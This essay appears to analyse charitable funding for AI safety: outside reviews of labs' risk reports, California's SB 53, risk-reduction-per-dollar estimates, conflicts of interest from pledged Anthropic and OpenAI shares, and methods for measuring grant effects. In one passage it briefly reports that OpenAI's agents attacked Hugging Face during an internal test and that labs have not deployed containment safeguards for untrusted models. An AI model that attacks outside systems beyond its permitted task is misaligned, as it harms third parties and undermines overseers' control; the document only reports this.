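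Other labs have accepted outside review. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of AI agents inside the companies, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Without charitable funding, labs could have paid commercial auditors, and government institutes would have done some of the work. The UK's AI Security Institute found one of the summer's incidents in its own tests, but no government body published comparable reviews of Anthropic's reports. Donors are probably responsible for most of this scrutiny, whatever its effect on the risk.

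### A California law

Charitable funding can also affect how AI developers behave by supporting groups that advocate for new laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. It also protects employees who reveal dangers. Its sponsors included Encode and the Secure AI Project, two advocacy groups that depend on donors. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety had co-sponsored.

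These groups clearly helped to shape the law, but they weren't alone. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Dario Amodei says that Anthropic played a "key role" in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. If the bill needed both Anthropic's support and the advocates' work, each could truthfully say that the bill wouldn't have passed without them, and a funder that took full credit would be counting a success that Anthropic could also count in full.

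California would probably have passed some law without the groups. After the veto, Newsom asked an expert panel for advice, and it recommended more transparency. The leading labs had also already published safety policies voluntarily. The groups most likely got the law passed sooner and made it broader. That has some value because a lab can drop a voluntary policy whenever competition makes it inconvenient.

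The law's effect on behaviour is less impressive. Anthropic wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for its legal duties. Nathan Calvin of Encode criticised the framework for being weaker than Anthropic's main safety policy and for having no binding rules on models used inside the company. Amodei defended it as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the law made only the weaker of Anthropic's two policies legally binding.

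Research on containing untrusted models can't protect anyone if labs don't use the safeguards it produces. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic, say that labs have often not deployed safeguards internally (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). This gap is significant because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

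SB 53 may not last in its present form, because a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would override significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought the bill wasn't clearly better than passing nothing. Donors who funded work on a state law may have to pay again to defend it or to get similar provisions into federal law.

### How safety work could raise the risk

Work that makes models safer can also make them more useful, so it may bring dangerous AI sooner. OpenAI's 2017 grant is the most disputed example, but training on human feedback is a clearer one because it made chatbots much easier to sell. Testing can also contribute, since a lab can use public hacking puzzles to train a model to hack better. Anthropic told METR that it had removed evidence from the November assessment because the evidence could help other developers move faster. If so, a more open report might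 have helped the public understand the risk but also increased it.

Another public test probably won't speed labs up much, because they already have thousands of internal tests and far more money than any evaluator. Outside scrutiny can also slow a lab down by giving it a reason to fix problems before it continues. The risk of speeding labs up is more serious for research that makes models better at following instructions, because labs can turn it into a product almost immediately.

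Evaluators' work carries a greater risk of false reassurance. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that labs give outside evaluators such as METR permanent access, and compared them to the government supervisors who work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the comparison is misleading because METR has too few staff, is socially close to Anthropic and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. Without a bank supervisor's legal powers, METR can only publish criticism or leave. If politicians believed that evaluators were already doing a supervisor's job, they might not create a real supervisor.

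METR's reviews are unlikely to reassure anyone who reads them. METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate, which a reviewer trying to please the company wouldn't have done. But most people won't read the reviews, and the summary "METR agrees that the risk is low," though accurate, leaves out the most important part. Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes that the companies' claims are still too vague for anyone to verify properly, and that evaluators should first produce and publish much more evidence. Nobody has shown that a lab took a greater risk or a politician dropped a rule because METR was involved. Harm from reassurance is still plausible, and would become more likely if labs gave evaluators more prominence without more power.

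Funded advocacy could also provoke a backlash. Sacks and the Department of War have attacked the donors' movement by name, and officials who dislike it may reject a sensible safety rule because of who proposed it. Amodei recalls that Anthropic supported SB 53 when regulation was very unpopular and doing so was "politically perilous". A donor could therefore make a good policy less likely by funding advocacy for it, especially if all the visible support came from the same few donors.

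However, companies that would have to obey new rules have their own reasons to oppose them, and would probably have found another way to attack the advocates. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that warnings about existential risk and calls to slow AI down reached a wider audience after the incidents of 2026. Advocacy groups that had spent years preparing proposals were better placed to use that attention. The backlash is real, but there is no good evidence that it has outweighed the gains from advocacy.

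### Risk reduced per dollar

Coefficient Giving claims it can direct outside donors to grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants. That ratio could be correct even if Good Ventures' marginal grants barely reduced the risk. Very few people have published an estimate of how much a given sum reduces the risk, and those who have mostly relied on judgment.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, gives one of the simplest estimates of how much funding could lower the risk. They assume a deliberately low 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as human extinction over the next century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1% of that risk. The spending would then lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.

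Most people who work on AI safety would choose a much higher starting risk, but they disagree widely about how high. In February 2026, 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in the field estimated the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. A quarter said 14% or less, a quarter said 50% or more, and the estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

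The table repeats Greaves and MacAskill's calculation with these answers. The last column shows the result if $1 billion prevents only 0.01% of the catastrophes.

| Starting risk | Reduction if $1B prevents 1% | Reduction if $1B prevents 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill) | 0.001 points | 0.00001 points |
| 5% (lowest survey answer) | 0.05 points | 0.0005 points |
| 14% (lower quartile) | 0.14 points | 0.0014 points |
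| 25% (median) | 0.25 points | 0.0025 points |
| 50% (upper quartile) | 0.50 points | 0.0050 points |
| 95% (highest survey answer) | 0.95 points | 0.0095 points |

Differences among the survey answers alone change the result 19-fold. The answers probably understate the uncertainty, because the respondents were attending an event about existential risk, and people who think the danger is small rarely do. In an earlier forecasting tournament, the middle 90% of nonzero estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. The survey question also covered every cause of extinction or loss of control, so the answers are too high a starting point for a calculation about AI alone.

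The share of catastrophes that the money prevents is even less certain. No data can rule out either 1% or 0.01%, which differ 100-fold. The estimate has to cover every step from the funded work's output to reduced harm, including steps where the evidence is weak or missing. It also has to account for what would have happened without the money. If governments or labs would have done half of the work anyway, the reduction is half as large.

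Whether this uncertainty matters depends on what else the money could fund. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today. At the median risk of 25%, if the $1 billion prevented 0.01% of catastrophes, it would save 200,000 lives on average, at $5,000 each. That is about as good as the best global health charities that GiveWell recommends, without counting anyone born later. With Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% starting risk, it would cost $12,500 per life even if the money prevented a full 1% of catastrophes. A donor who cares only about people alive today could reasonably choose either cause. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would favour AI safety over a much wider range of assumptions.

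The two inputs may not be independent either. People who put the risk at 95% often think that the problem is extremely hard and that competition will overwhelm any attempt to solve it, so they should expect $1 billion to prevent a smaller share of catastrophes than people who put the risk at 25% would expect. The bottom row of the table is therefore probably too optimistic.

The next billion dollars may also achieve less than the last. The people surveyed in February broadly agreed, in papers they wrote for the event, that the field was short of talent more than money. Asked to pick up to three areas that most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of respondents chose technical safety research, while more chose advocacy, policy and work aimed at companies. If they are right, a donor who simply adds to the existing mix of grants will get less than the average result.

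The calculation leaves out possible harms. With the median starting risk, $1 billion that prevents 1% of catastrophes reduces the risk by 0.25 percentage points, or 0.125 points if half of the work would have happened anyway. If each year of lost preparation adds 1 percentage point to the risk, as assumed for the 2017 OpenAI grant, the spending would cancel out the smaller reduction if it also brought powerful AI forward by about six and a half weeks. Spending $1 billion on research that makes models more useful could easily do that, though spending it on outside testing would be very unlikely to.

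## Money that comes from AI companies' own success

Outside testing is unlikely to speed AI up, which makes it one of the safer things to fund. But the donors who could fund much more of it often own part of a company being tested. In 2025, most AI safety philanthropy came from older fortunes, made at companies such as Facebook and Skype. By the end of 2026, charitable pledges of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI were worth enough to fund the whole field many times over.

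This money affects both main arguments about the funding. People who say the sums are too small now have to account for pledges of more than $100 billion. The concern about funders' influence also has a new basis, because a funder may lose money when a grantee finds a problem.

### The pledges and their value

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. The Associated Press puts the value of the pledged equity at $112 billion at the listing price. At Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion, it was worth about $38 billion.

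Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, if its stockholders approve. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. If the baseline were $1.5 trillion and the company's value rose by half, to $2.25 trillion, the fund could grow from 5% of the company to 7%, and its value could more than double, from $75 billion to $157.5 billion.

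The table shows the value of both commitments at three share prices. The opening price is from *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026), and the next day's closing price is from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

| Commitment | Listing price, $83 | First trade, $111.50 | Close on November 20, $88.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112B | $150B | $120B |
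| Public Benefit Fund | $75B | $101B | $80B |

Published values of the fund differ because reporters use different valuations of the company. Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, puts the fund at $100 billion, which assumes Anthropic is worth $2 trillion, a value it reached only briefly on its first morning of trading. Bhuiyan (2026), in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, values the company at $1.3 trillion with shares at $97, while others calculated $1.5 trillion with shares at $83. These figures imply 13.4 billion and 18.1 billion shares, respectively. The larger count probably includes options and other shares that staff don't yet own. Using the smaller count, 5% of Anthropic at $88.91 a share would be worth about $60 billion instead of $80 billion.

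Anthropic's staff are giving shares too, and the company matches their gifts. For early hires it gave three shares for every one donated, so a $1 million gift became $4 million. About half of the staff take part, according to Olson. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Approval to Put 5% of Shares in Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the fund and the pledges by founders and staff total roughly 20% of the company. On the larger share count, the founders' pledge is about 7.5%, which leaves about 7.5% for the staff's pledges. Shareholders bear part of the cost, which Anthropic showed prospective investors as a non-cash expense (Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*).

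The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, already owns 26% of OpenAI and has the power to appoint the company's board. Olson values the stake at $130 billion, which implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion. At the $852 billion valuation reported during Musk's trial, the stake would be worth about $222 billion.

Good Ventures' position is less clear. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's earliest investors, and a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The couple haven't named the nonprofit. Bass (2026), a hostile critic of Anthropic, claims that Good Ventures holds the stock, that its value grew from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and that it makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Growth on that scale is plausible for an early stake in Anthropic, but the claim goes well beyond what the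 spokesperson has said, so it needs confirmation from Good Ventures' tax filings.

### How much could reach AI safety

AI safety groups can't spend most of this money yet. The founders' pledge isn't binding and has no dates or named recipients, according to Focal News' *Anthropic's Seven Cofounders Pledge 80% of Equity* (2026). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will then use donor-advised funds, accounts that provide a tax deduction immediately but hold the money until the donor chooses charities to receive it.

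Anthropic, by contrast, expects to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private sale of shares, according to Zinner. That would be about as much as its founders have promised to give eventually to all charities.

Much of the charitable money will also go to other causes. Anthropic says the Public Benefit Fund might address AI's effect on jobs, for example, and plans to keep most of its safety research inside the company. The Associated Press reports that poverty and animal welfare groups are preparing for donations, and that at least one co-founder will give to a savings programme for American children. The OpenAI Foundation is expected to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, about 0.1% of its stake. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, but this covers every cause and assumes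 that both companies go public (Stan).

If the founders gave away $120 billion evenly over 20 years and the share price didn't change, they would give $6 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would add $600 million a year, about a third of the field's expected total for 2026. If half did, it would add $3 billion and bring the field's total to about $4.85 billion, which is still only about 7% of what Anthropic alone spends in a year at its latest rate.

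The argument that the sums are too small is weaker than it was, but donors still couldn't match the labs' spending. They could easily pay for more independent testing, but a shortage of access and good staff would limit it. They would also need people to choose the grants. In 2025, three investigators on Coefficient Giving's technical safety team handled over $140 million. At that rate, an extra $3 billion a year would require about 64 more investigators, and the whole field probably had no more than 60 serious grant evaluators at the time.

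### How a conflict could arise

A donor who owns shares in an AI lab gets richer when the lab's value rises. Some of the donor's grantees assess that lab's models or lobby for laws that would restrict the lab. Their findings could lower the lab's value, so a grantee may soften a report without being asked, expecting the donor to dislike bad news.

Suppose a donor owns $8 billion of Anthropic shares and gives $5 million a year to a group that tests Anthropic's models. If the group publishes a serious flaw and the share price falls by 1%, the donor's shares lose $80 million in value, 16 times the annual grant. The donor may not mind, but the group's director has to guess how the donor feels, and can't easily ask without seeming to offer a gentler report.

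The conflict remains even if the donor plans to give everything away. The donor wouldn't profit personally, but the $80 million would come out of future grants. At $5,000 per life saved, roughly the cost for the best global health charities, that money could save 16,000 lives. A generous donor could sincerely believe that a harsh report would do more harm than good, which could make it easier to justify putting pressure on the grantee.

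The money could also favour some kinds of work when donors choose what to fund. People who take jobs at Anthropic have usually decided that a careful company should build powerful AI. Few are likely to fund a campaign to shut it down, and critics inside the field expect their gifts to go mainly to technical research. The Public Benefit Fund can't use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. This stops Anthropic from buying political influence through the fund, but it also stops the fund from paying anyone to lobby for stricter laws than Anthropic wants.

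But Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees don't all agree. A few wealthy dissenters could fund a campaign group that most of their colleagues dislike.

Bass thinks evaluators who depend on Anthropic's wealth have a reason to exaggerate the danger of AI, because warnings create hype for Anthropic's models and support for rules that protect it from competitors. Critics inside the field fear that the same money will make evaluators play the danger down. The financial interest alone doesn't show which of them is right, because nobody knows whether a frightening report raises or lowers the value of a lab's shares. METR's reviews don't fit either account very well, because METR accepted Anthropic's low rating of the risk but criticised the evidence for it.

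### Who receives the money

In Manifund's November list, Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) account for about $1.31 billion of the roughly $1.85 billion expected in 2026, or 71%. All three get most or all of their money from a person or foundation that has held a stake in a frontier lab. Tallinn pays for more than half of SFF's main 2026 round, which may give it some independence from Moskovitz, but he also led Anthropic's first large investment round, in 2021.

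The equivalent share for 2025 was 78%, so the conflict existed before the listing. Moskovitz and Tallinn were rich before they invested in Anthropic, so the 71% doesn't mean that most of the field's money comes from selling lab shares. Only the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, about 14% of the 2026 total, clearly depends on a lab's success.

An unsigned 2026 newsletter article, *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, traces the funding of several groups that judge the labs. It has errors, such as giving $336 million as both Coefficient Giving's AI safety total since 2017 and its total for all causes since 2011. Its account of individual groups is more useful, and the table combines that account with each group's record of criticism.

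| Group | Connection to lab investors | Criticism of a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Large grants from Coefficient Giving | Helped to investigate OpenAI's agents |
| METR | Its predecessor received about $1.5M from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and it has since sought other donors | Found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's risk reports |
| SaferAI, which rates labs' safety practices | Tallinn is its main funder | Lowered Anthropic's score three times |
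| Center for AI Safety | Open Philanthropy supplied nearly half of its revenue in 2022 and 2023 | Its director attacked a research area that Anthropic's leaders favoured |

Bass calls METR an evaluator "on Anthropic's payroll", but offers only a chain of donors as evidence. Even if some of METR's donors benefit from Anthropic's shares, their donations aren't payments from Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* lists the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's newer supporters.

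SaferAI has a more direct connection. According to the same article, an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and has commented on how it calculates its ratings, yet SaferAI publishes no policy on disclosing conflicts of interest. In medicine, a drug company that paid for research on its own product would normally have to disclose this. AI has no such requirement, and existing safeguards mostly cover other problems. For instance, the Long-Term Future Fund has norms on personal relationships, but its manager's account of them doesn't mention donors' investments. OpenAI didn't pay METR or Redwood for their investigation, which removed one conflict of interest but not any that came from their donors' shares.

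Personal ties make the problem harder to solve through disclosure alone. Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and is married to Anthropic's president, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. The article found no evidence that he has influenced the funder's grants since then. But a grantee might hesitate to criticise a company where its funder's co-founder works.

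### Whether safeguards are enough

The head of Wild Animal Initiative, an animal welfare charity, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having several donors protects a group if one loses interest, but it gives much less protection from conflicts of interest if the donors own shares in the same company. For example, if a group gets a quarter of its budget from each of four donors and three of them hold Anthropic stock, 75% of its budget comes from people who benefit when Anthropic does well.

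Donors can also give up personal ownership of their shares. Moskovitz and Tuna transferred theirs to a nonprofit, so a rise in Anthropic's share price no longer makes them richer. It could still enlarge the budget for their favourite causes, and since they haven't named the nonprofit, grantees can't tell whether their next grant depends on the share price. The arrangement would be more convincing if the nonprofit had independent trustees and played no part in AI safety grants. The Public Benefit Fund has no such separation from the company, because Anthropic will own it outright.

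Moskovitz acts like an investor who cares about more than the share price. In a New York Times article quoted by Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, he said that he and Tuna had invested to promote safety, and he has publicly worried that Anthropic is moving too fast. A grantee who raises the same worry probably has little to fear from him, but it would take more courage to argue that he should never have invested.

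The most practical defence of taking the money is that there isn't enough from other sources. A group that refused money from all three funders with ties to lab investors would have to compete for the remaining $540 million or so. That is nearly as much as the whole field received in 2025, so a few evaluators could certainly rely on it, but the whole field would have to shrink back to about its 2025 size. Some of the $540 million may also come from people with lab shares, since Longview and several pooled funds don't fully disclose their donors' investments. Government money isn't always separate from the labs either, since Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute to the UK's Alignment Project.

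Refusing the money makes most sense for groups that mainly evaluate particular labs. Readers of an evaluator's report often can't see the evidence, so they have to trust the evaluator. A research group that studies how models deceive people can publish its methods and let others check them.

### What public criticism can prove

Defenders of this funding point out that grantees do criticise the labs, as Encode did with Anthropic over SB 53. Such criticism shows that lab investors' money doesn't always buy silence. It also gives other grantees some reassurance, especially if the critic keeps its funding afterwards.

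Redwood's investigation embarrassed OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors, so a donor with Anthropic shares could even have gained from it. That makes it weak evidence that Redwood would be equally blunt about Anthropic. METR's reviews and SaferAI's lower scores are better evidence because they concern Anthropic itself.

SaferAI lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7, but still ranked it first among the 12 companies it assessed. Anthropic may have the best safety practices, SaferAI may be slightly too generous to it, or both. The cuts show that SaferAI was willing to publish bad news about Anthropic, but not whether an evaluator without Tallinn's money would have given it 1.7 or 1.4.

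Outsiders also can't learn from public criticism what groups decided not to publish. Suppose ten groups find serious problems at a lab, four publish them and six keep quiet to protect their funding. Outsiders see four critical reports and conclude that grantees speak freely, because they can't tell the six silent groups from groups that found nothing wrong. Donors might truthfully say they never asked anyone to keep quiet.

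### If the shares fall

Anthropic's first two days of trading showed how unstable this money is. Its shares opened at $111.50 and ended the first day at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). They closed at $88.91 the next day. The founders' pledge lost about $30 billion in value between the first trade and the second day's close, which equals 16 years of AI safety philanthropy at the 2026 rate.

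A fall in an AI company's share price would hurt a foundation in proportion to how much of its wealth is in those shares. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 70% in one lab, and spends a tenth of its assets each year. If the lab's shares halve in value, the foundation's assets fall to $6.5 billion and its annual budget falls from $1 billion to $650 million. If it has already promised $600 million of that year's money to existing grantees, it has $50 million left for new grants instead of $400 million. The total budget has fallen by 35%, but the money available to groups without a grant, which are often the newest ones, has fallen by 88%.

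FTX is the obvious precedent. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, notes that Anthropic's shares could create the largest concentration of such wealth since Bankman-Fried's. In 2022, some people left their jobs for AI safety work because FTX's money seemed likely to expand the field. A fall in Anthropic's shares would probably be less damaging than FTX's collapse, which ended its giving. If the shares fell 90% from $88.91, the founders' pledge would still be worth $12 billion, over six years of the field's current funding. But a larger field would also have more salaries to pay, and so more to lose if funding fell.

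Groups with savings can survive a bad year. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, but it spent $2.9 million that year and kept working, because its reserves gave it time to find more money. The drop may also be smaller than it looks, since US charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the year they receive the promise.

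How much a fall in the value of lab shares would matter also depends on its cause. If AI progress stalled, the danger would probably grow more slowly too, and the field would need less money. In that case, lab shares are sensible for a safety donor to own, since they are worth most when AI is advancing fastest. If a serious accident caused the fall, safety budgets would shrink just when governments and the public most wanted independent investigators. Budgets could also shrink if a less careful rival overtook Anthropic, and the risk from AI might rise at the same time.

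Campaign groups whose funding depends on AI companies' share prices also have a financial reason not to push governments to slow the labs down, because success could reduce their future funding.

Donors could reduce these problems by selling their lab shares gradually and putting the proceeds in ordinary investments. Safety budgets would then depend less on one company's share price, and a report critical of the lab would cost the donor little. But a founder who sold in February would have had about a third as much to give away as one who waited until the November listing.

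## How the question could be tested

Most of the money expected from lab shares hasn't been spent yet, so researchers could still decide what to measure before it arrives. They would first need to turn the three arguments about funding into testable predictions.

| What to observe | The sums are too small | Influence lowers the risk | Funders remake the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research topics after a funding change | Little change in what matters, because labs and AI progress set the direction | A lasting move towards neglected safety problems | A move towards the funder's favourite topics, while others shrink |
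| Careers of applicants near the cut-off | Similar careers, or different ones with no effect on labs | Accepted applicants more often reach jobs with power over AI | Accepted applicants stay, and rejected ones with other views leave |
| Labs' adoption of funded work | Rare, or labs would have done the same anyway | Labs change decisions because of it | Mostly other grantees use it |
| Views that grantees express | No change that affects labs | Grantees keep their own views and persuade decision-makers | Grantees move towards the funder's views and criticise it less |

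Someone who thinks the sums are too small could accept big changes in topics, careers and opinions, as long as the labs would have behaved the same way anyway, so that argument depends mainly on the third row. The other two arguments could both be right, because a funder might narrow the field and still lower the risk. Career outcomes alone can't distinguish them, since both predict that accepted applicants do better.

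The predictions also need numbers and dates, because a claim like "labs will adopt the work" is too vague to be proved wrong. A testable version would be "two of the three largest labs will change a written release rule because of the work by the end of 2028."

### Lotteries among near-equal applicants

A lottery is the most reliable way to learn how a grant affects its recipient. Reviewers reject the weak applications, and the funder draws winners at random from those the reviewers can't confidently rank. The winners and losers are alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the award or from chance. The funder needs a list of everyone in the draw, a record of who won, and the same follow-up for both groups, including people who left the field.

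Several science funders have already chosen grants this way, drawing at random from applications above a quality threshold. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) lists the European Research Council, the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among them. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues treated the New Zealand draw as an experiment in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (2024), following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published at 0.95 times the rate of losers and gained citations at 1.06 times the rate, so winning had no clear effect on either.

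But the study was small, with only 88 people. The 95% interval for the ratio of publications ran from 0.67 to 1.39, so the grants could have done anything from cutting output by a third to raising it by 39%. Some unsuccessful applicants may also have found money elsewhere. The comparison therefore measures the effect of winning this grant, which could be much smaller than the effect of having any funding.

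A lottery can also change which research gets money. *Funding high-risk research*, by Vingre, describes an evaluation that compared 1000 Ideas, an Austrian lottery programme, with the Austrian Science Fund's ordinary grants. Applicants' past citations mattered less in the lottery programme, and signs of unusual or interdisciplinary work mattered more. A funder worried about choosing people like itself could try a similar lottery, although a jury still decides who enters the draw.

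No AI safety funder appears to have reported running a lottery. MATS objects that volunteer mentors want to choose their own fellows, but this wouldn't apply to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which gives many small grants without mentors. The LTFF was receiving 90 applications a month in 2023 (Bergal 2023). If a tenth of these were too close for reviewers to rank, about 108 applicants a year could enter a lottery.

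Even a tenth may be too high. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that Swiss panels allowed to use random selection for fellowships did so for only 8 of 134 applications. A funder could include more people in the draw by lowering the threshold, but then a proposal would sometimes lose to a clearly worse one. *A Principled Approach* criticises existing lotteries for allowing this.

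### Comparisons just above and below a cut-off

A funder that doesn't want to run a lottery can use its old records. If a programme accepts everyone who scores at least 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably very similar. A jump in later outcomes at 70 would suggest that the programme made a difference. Researchers need every applicant's score, the cut-off, the decision, any exceptions and the later outcomes.

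This method works because scores near the funding cutoff depend partly on luck. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) cites an Australian analysis of 620 successful grants, which found that 59% would sometimes have missed out on funding if different reviewers had scored them.

A much larger study covered more than 109,000 applications to six funders in Europe and North America, according to FNR, the Luxembourg research fund that took part. Of the researchers who won early-career funding, 26% later won further grants, compared with 15% of those who were rejected. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%. Most of the 11-point gap therefore came from differences between the applicants. An AI safety fellowship that compared its alumni with everyone it had rejected could greatly exaggerate its effect in the same way.

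The other results are mixed:

- **United States.** Researchers who narrowly missed a grant from the National Institutes of Health received $0.29 million less from it over the next five years than narrow winners, but the gap disappeared in the following five (*Early-career setback and future career impact*).
- **United Kingdom.** Early-career medical grants led to more research income later but no other overall difference in academic output, although women who won did gain citations (*Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*).
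- **European Union.** European Research Council grants had a limited overall effect on productivity, with gains only for top-ranked winners in some fields (IZA's *Does winning an ERC grant improve scientific productivity in the long run?* (2023)).

Winning a grant seems to help people get more funding, at least for a while, more reliably than it improves their research. An AI safety programme that counted later grants as success could therefore report a large effect even if it had not improved its alumni's research.

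The design is also weaker when funders make exceptions. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* warns that it has limitations if a funder skips several competitive proposals to fund lower-ranked ones that suit its priorities. MATS would face this problem too. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines applicants who advanced by unusual routes, including 14 who had failed the second stage. Mentors still ranked eight of them. Researchers can allow for such exceptions only if the programme has recorded them.

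No AI safety funder appears to have published a cut-off study either. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* suggests a simple main outcome for the comparison Thomas-Walters recommends to talent programmes: whether each applicant was working full time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision. The result would help a funder decide whether to pay for ten more places.

### How many people a study needs

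If 60% of 100 funded applicants and 45% of 100 unfunded ones remained in the field after three years, the difference would be 0.15. The standard error, which measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance, would be √(0.60 × 0.40/100 + 0.45 × 0.55/100), or about 0.07. The difference would therefore be about 2.15 standard errors from zero, above the 1.96 that researchers usually require to call a result statistically significant.

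A study of this size could easily miss the same effect, though. If the true difference is 15 points, the observed difference will be smaller about half the time, and the study has only about a 57% chance of reaching 1.96. For an 80% chance, the number needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170.

If the true difference were only 5 percentage points, with 50% of funded applicants staying, each group would need about 1,560 people, far more than any single AI safety programme could provide near its cut-off.

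An LTFF lottery that enrolled 108 people a year would take just over three years to reach 340 people, and the last outcomes would be known three years after that. Many people in the field expect very powerful AI before then. Researchers could avoid the wait by using old records, because people who applied in 2022 have already had more than three years to stay in the field or leave it.

Funders also reject many more applicants than they accept. With five unfunded people for each funded one, a study would need only about 101 funded people and 505 unfunded ones to have the same 80% chance. But to find that many, researchers would probably have to include applicants further below the cut-off, who would be less similar to the funded ones.

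Even a clear result could be misleading if the two groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose employers have 105 jobs for the 200 people in the first example and fill all of them. The award gives its winners an advantage, so employers hire 60 of them and 45 of the others. Without the award, employers would still have hired 105 people. The study would find a 15-percentage-point difference even though the award hadn't added anyone to the field.

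### Sudden gains and losses of money

Lotteries and cut-offs compare individuals, so they can't show what happens to a whole field when a major donor arrives or leaves. To study that, researchers can track how affected groups change after the donor's arrival or departure, and compare them with similar groups that kept their usual funding. They need the dates of grants, the share of each group's budget that came from the donor, and several years of papers and public statements from before and after the change. Manifund's *Trace*, a database that combines public records of AI safety grants, could supply some of the grant data, but it can't include grants that funders never disclosed.

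A US stimulus law briefly allowed the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute to fund 165 projects that its ranking would normally have ruled out. Wang reports that their citation impact per dollar was statistically indistinguishable from that of 458 projects that ranked high enough for normal funding. This is mildly encouraging for donors who worry that AI safety's rapid growth has used up the best opportunities. But finding no clear difference doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, and citations don't measure safety.

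Studies like this mostly measure scientists' output. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) is about how grants affect the direction of research, which is closer to the dispute about AI safety funders.

LTFF has data for a better study of the 2022 funding collapse than any yet published. It raised its bar for grants at the end of that year because less money was available, and Bergal estimates that the new bar would have excluded 28% of its earlier 2022 grants. Applicants who scored between the old and new bars could get money in early 2022 but not in 2023, so researchers could compare what the early 2022 applicants and the 2023 applicants in that range did afterwards.

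OpenAI released ChatGPT at almost the same time, so people who applied in 2023 also faced a different job market. Researchers could estimate that effect from applicants who scored above the bar in both periods, and subtract it. This would work only if LTFF's reviewers scored applications the same way in both periods and the job market changed equally for weaker and stronger applicants.

The next big change may come in spring 2027, when Anthropic's staff can sell or give away more of their shares, or it may come from a crash. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the frontier labs' value or revenue is to fall by about 80% within two years. One respondent quotes an estimate of 10% from Claude and says they would have guessed higher, if anything.

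Researchers could publish a plan for either event now, naming the groups they will follow and the results that would count against each argument. This would stop them from choosing whichever comparison looked best afterwards. A crash would still be hard to interpret, because it would affect donations, jobs at the labs and perhaps AI progress at the same time.

### Tracing a decision to its sources

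Researchers have to study individually why a lab delayed a model or why a government wrote a particular rule, because comparing hundreds of applicants can't explain such decisions. They would collect dated drafts, meeting notes and emails, interview people who supported and opposed the decision, and look for the earliest proposal. They would also need to check other explanations, such as a recent accident, a competitor's announcement or an employee who had wanted the change for years.

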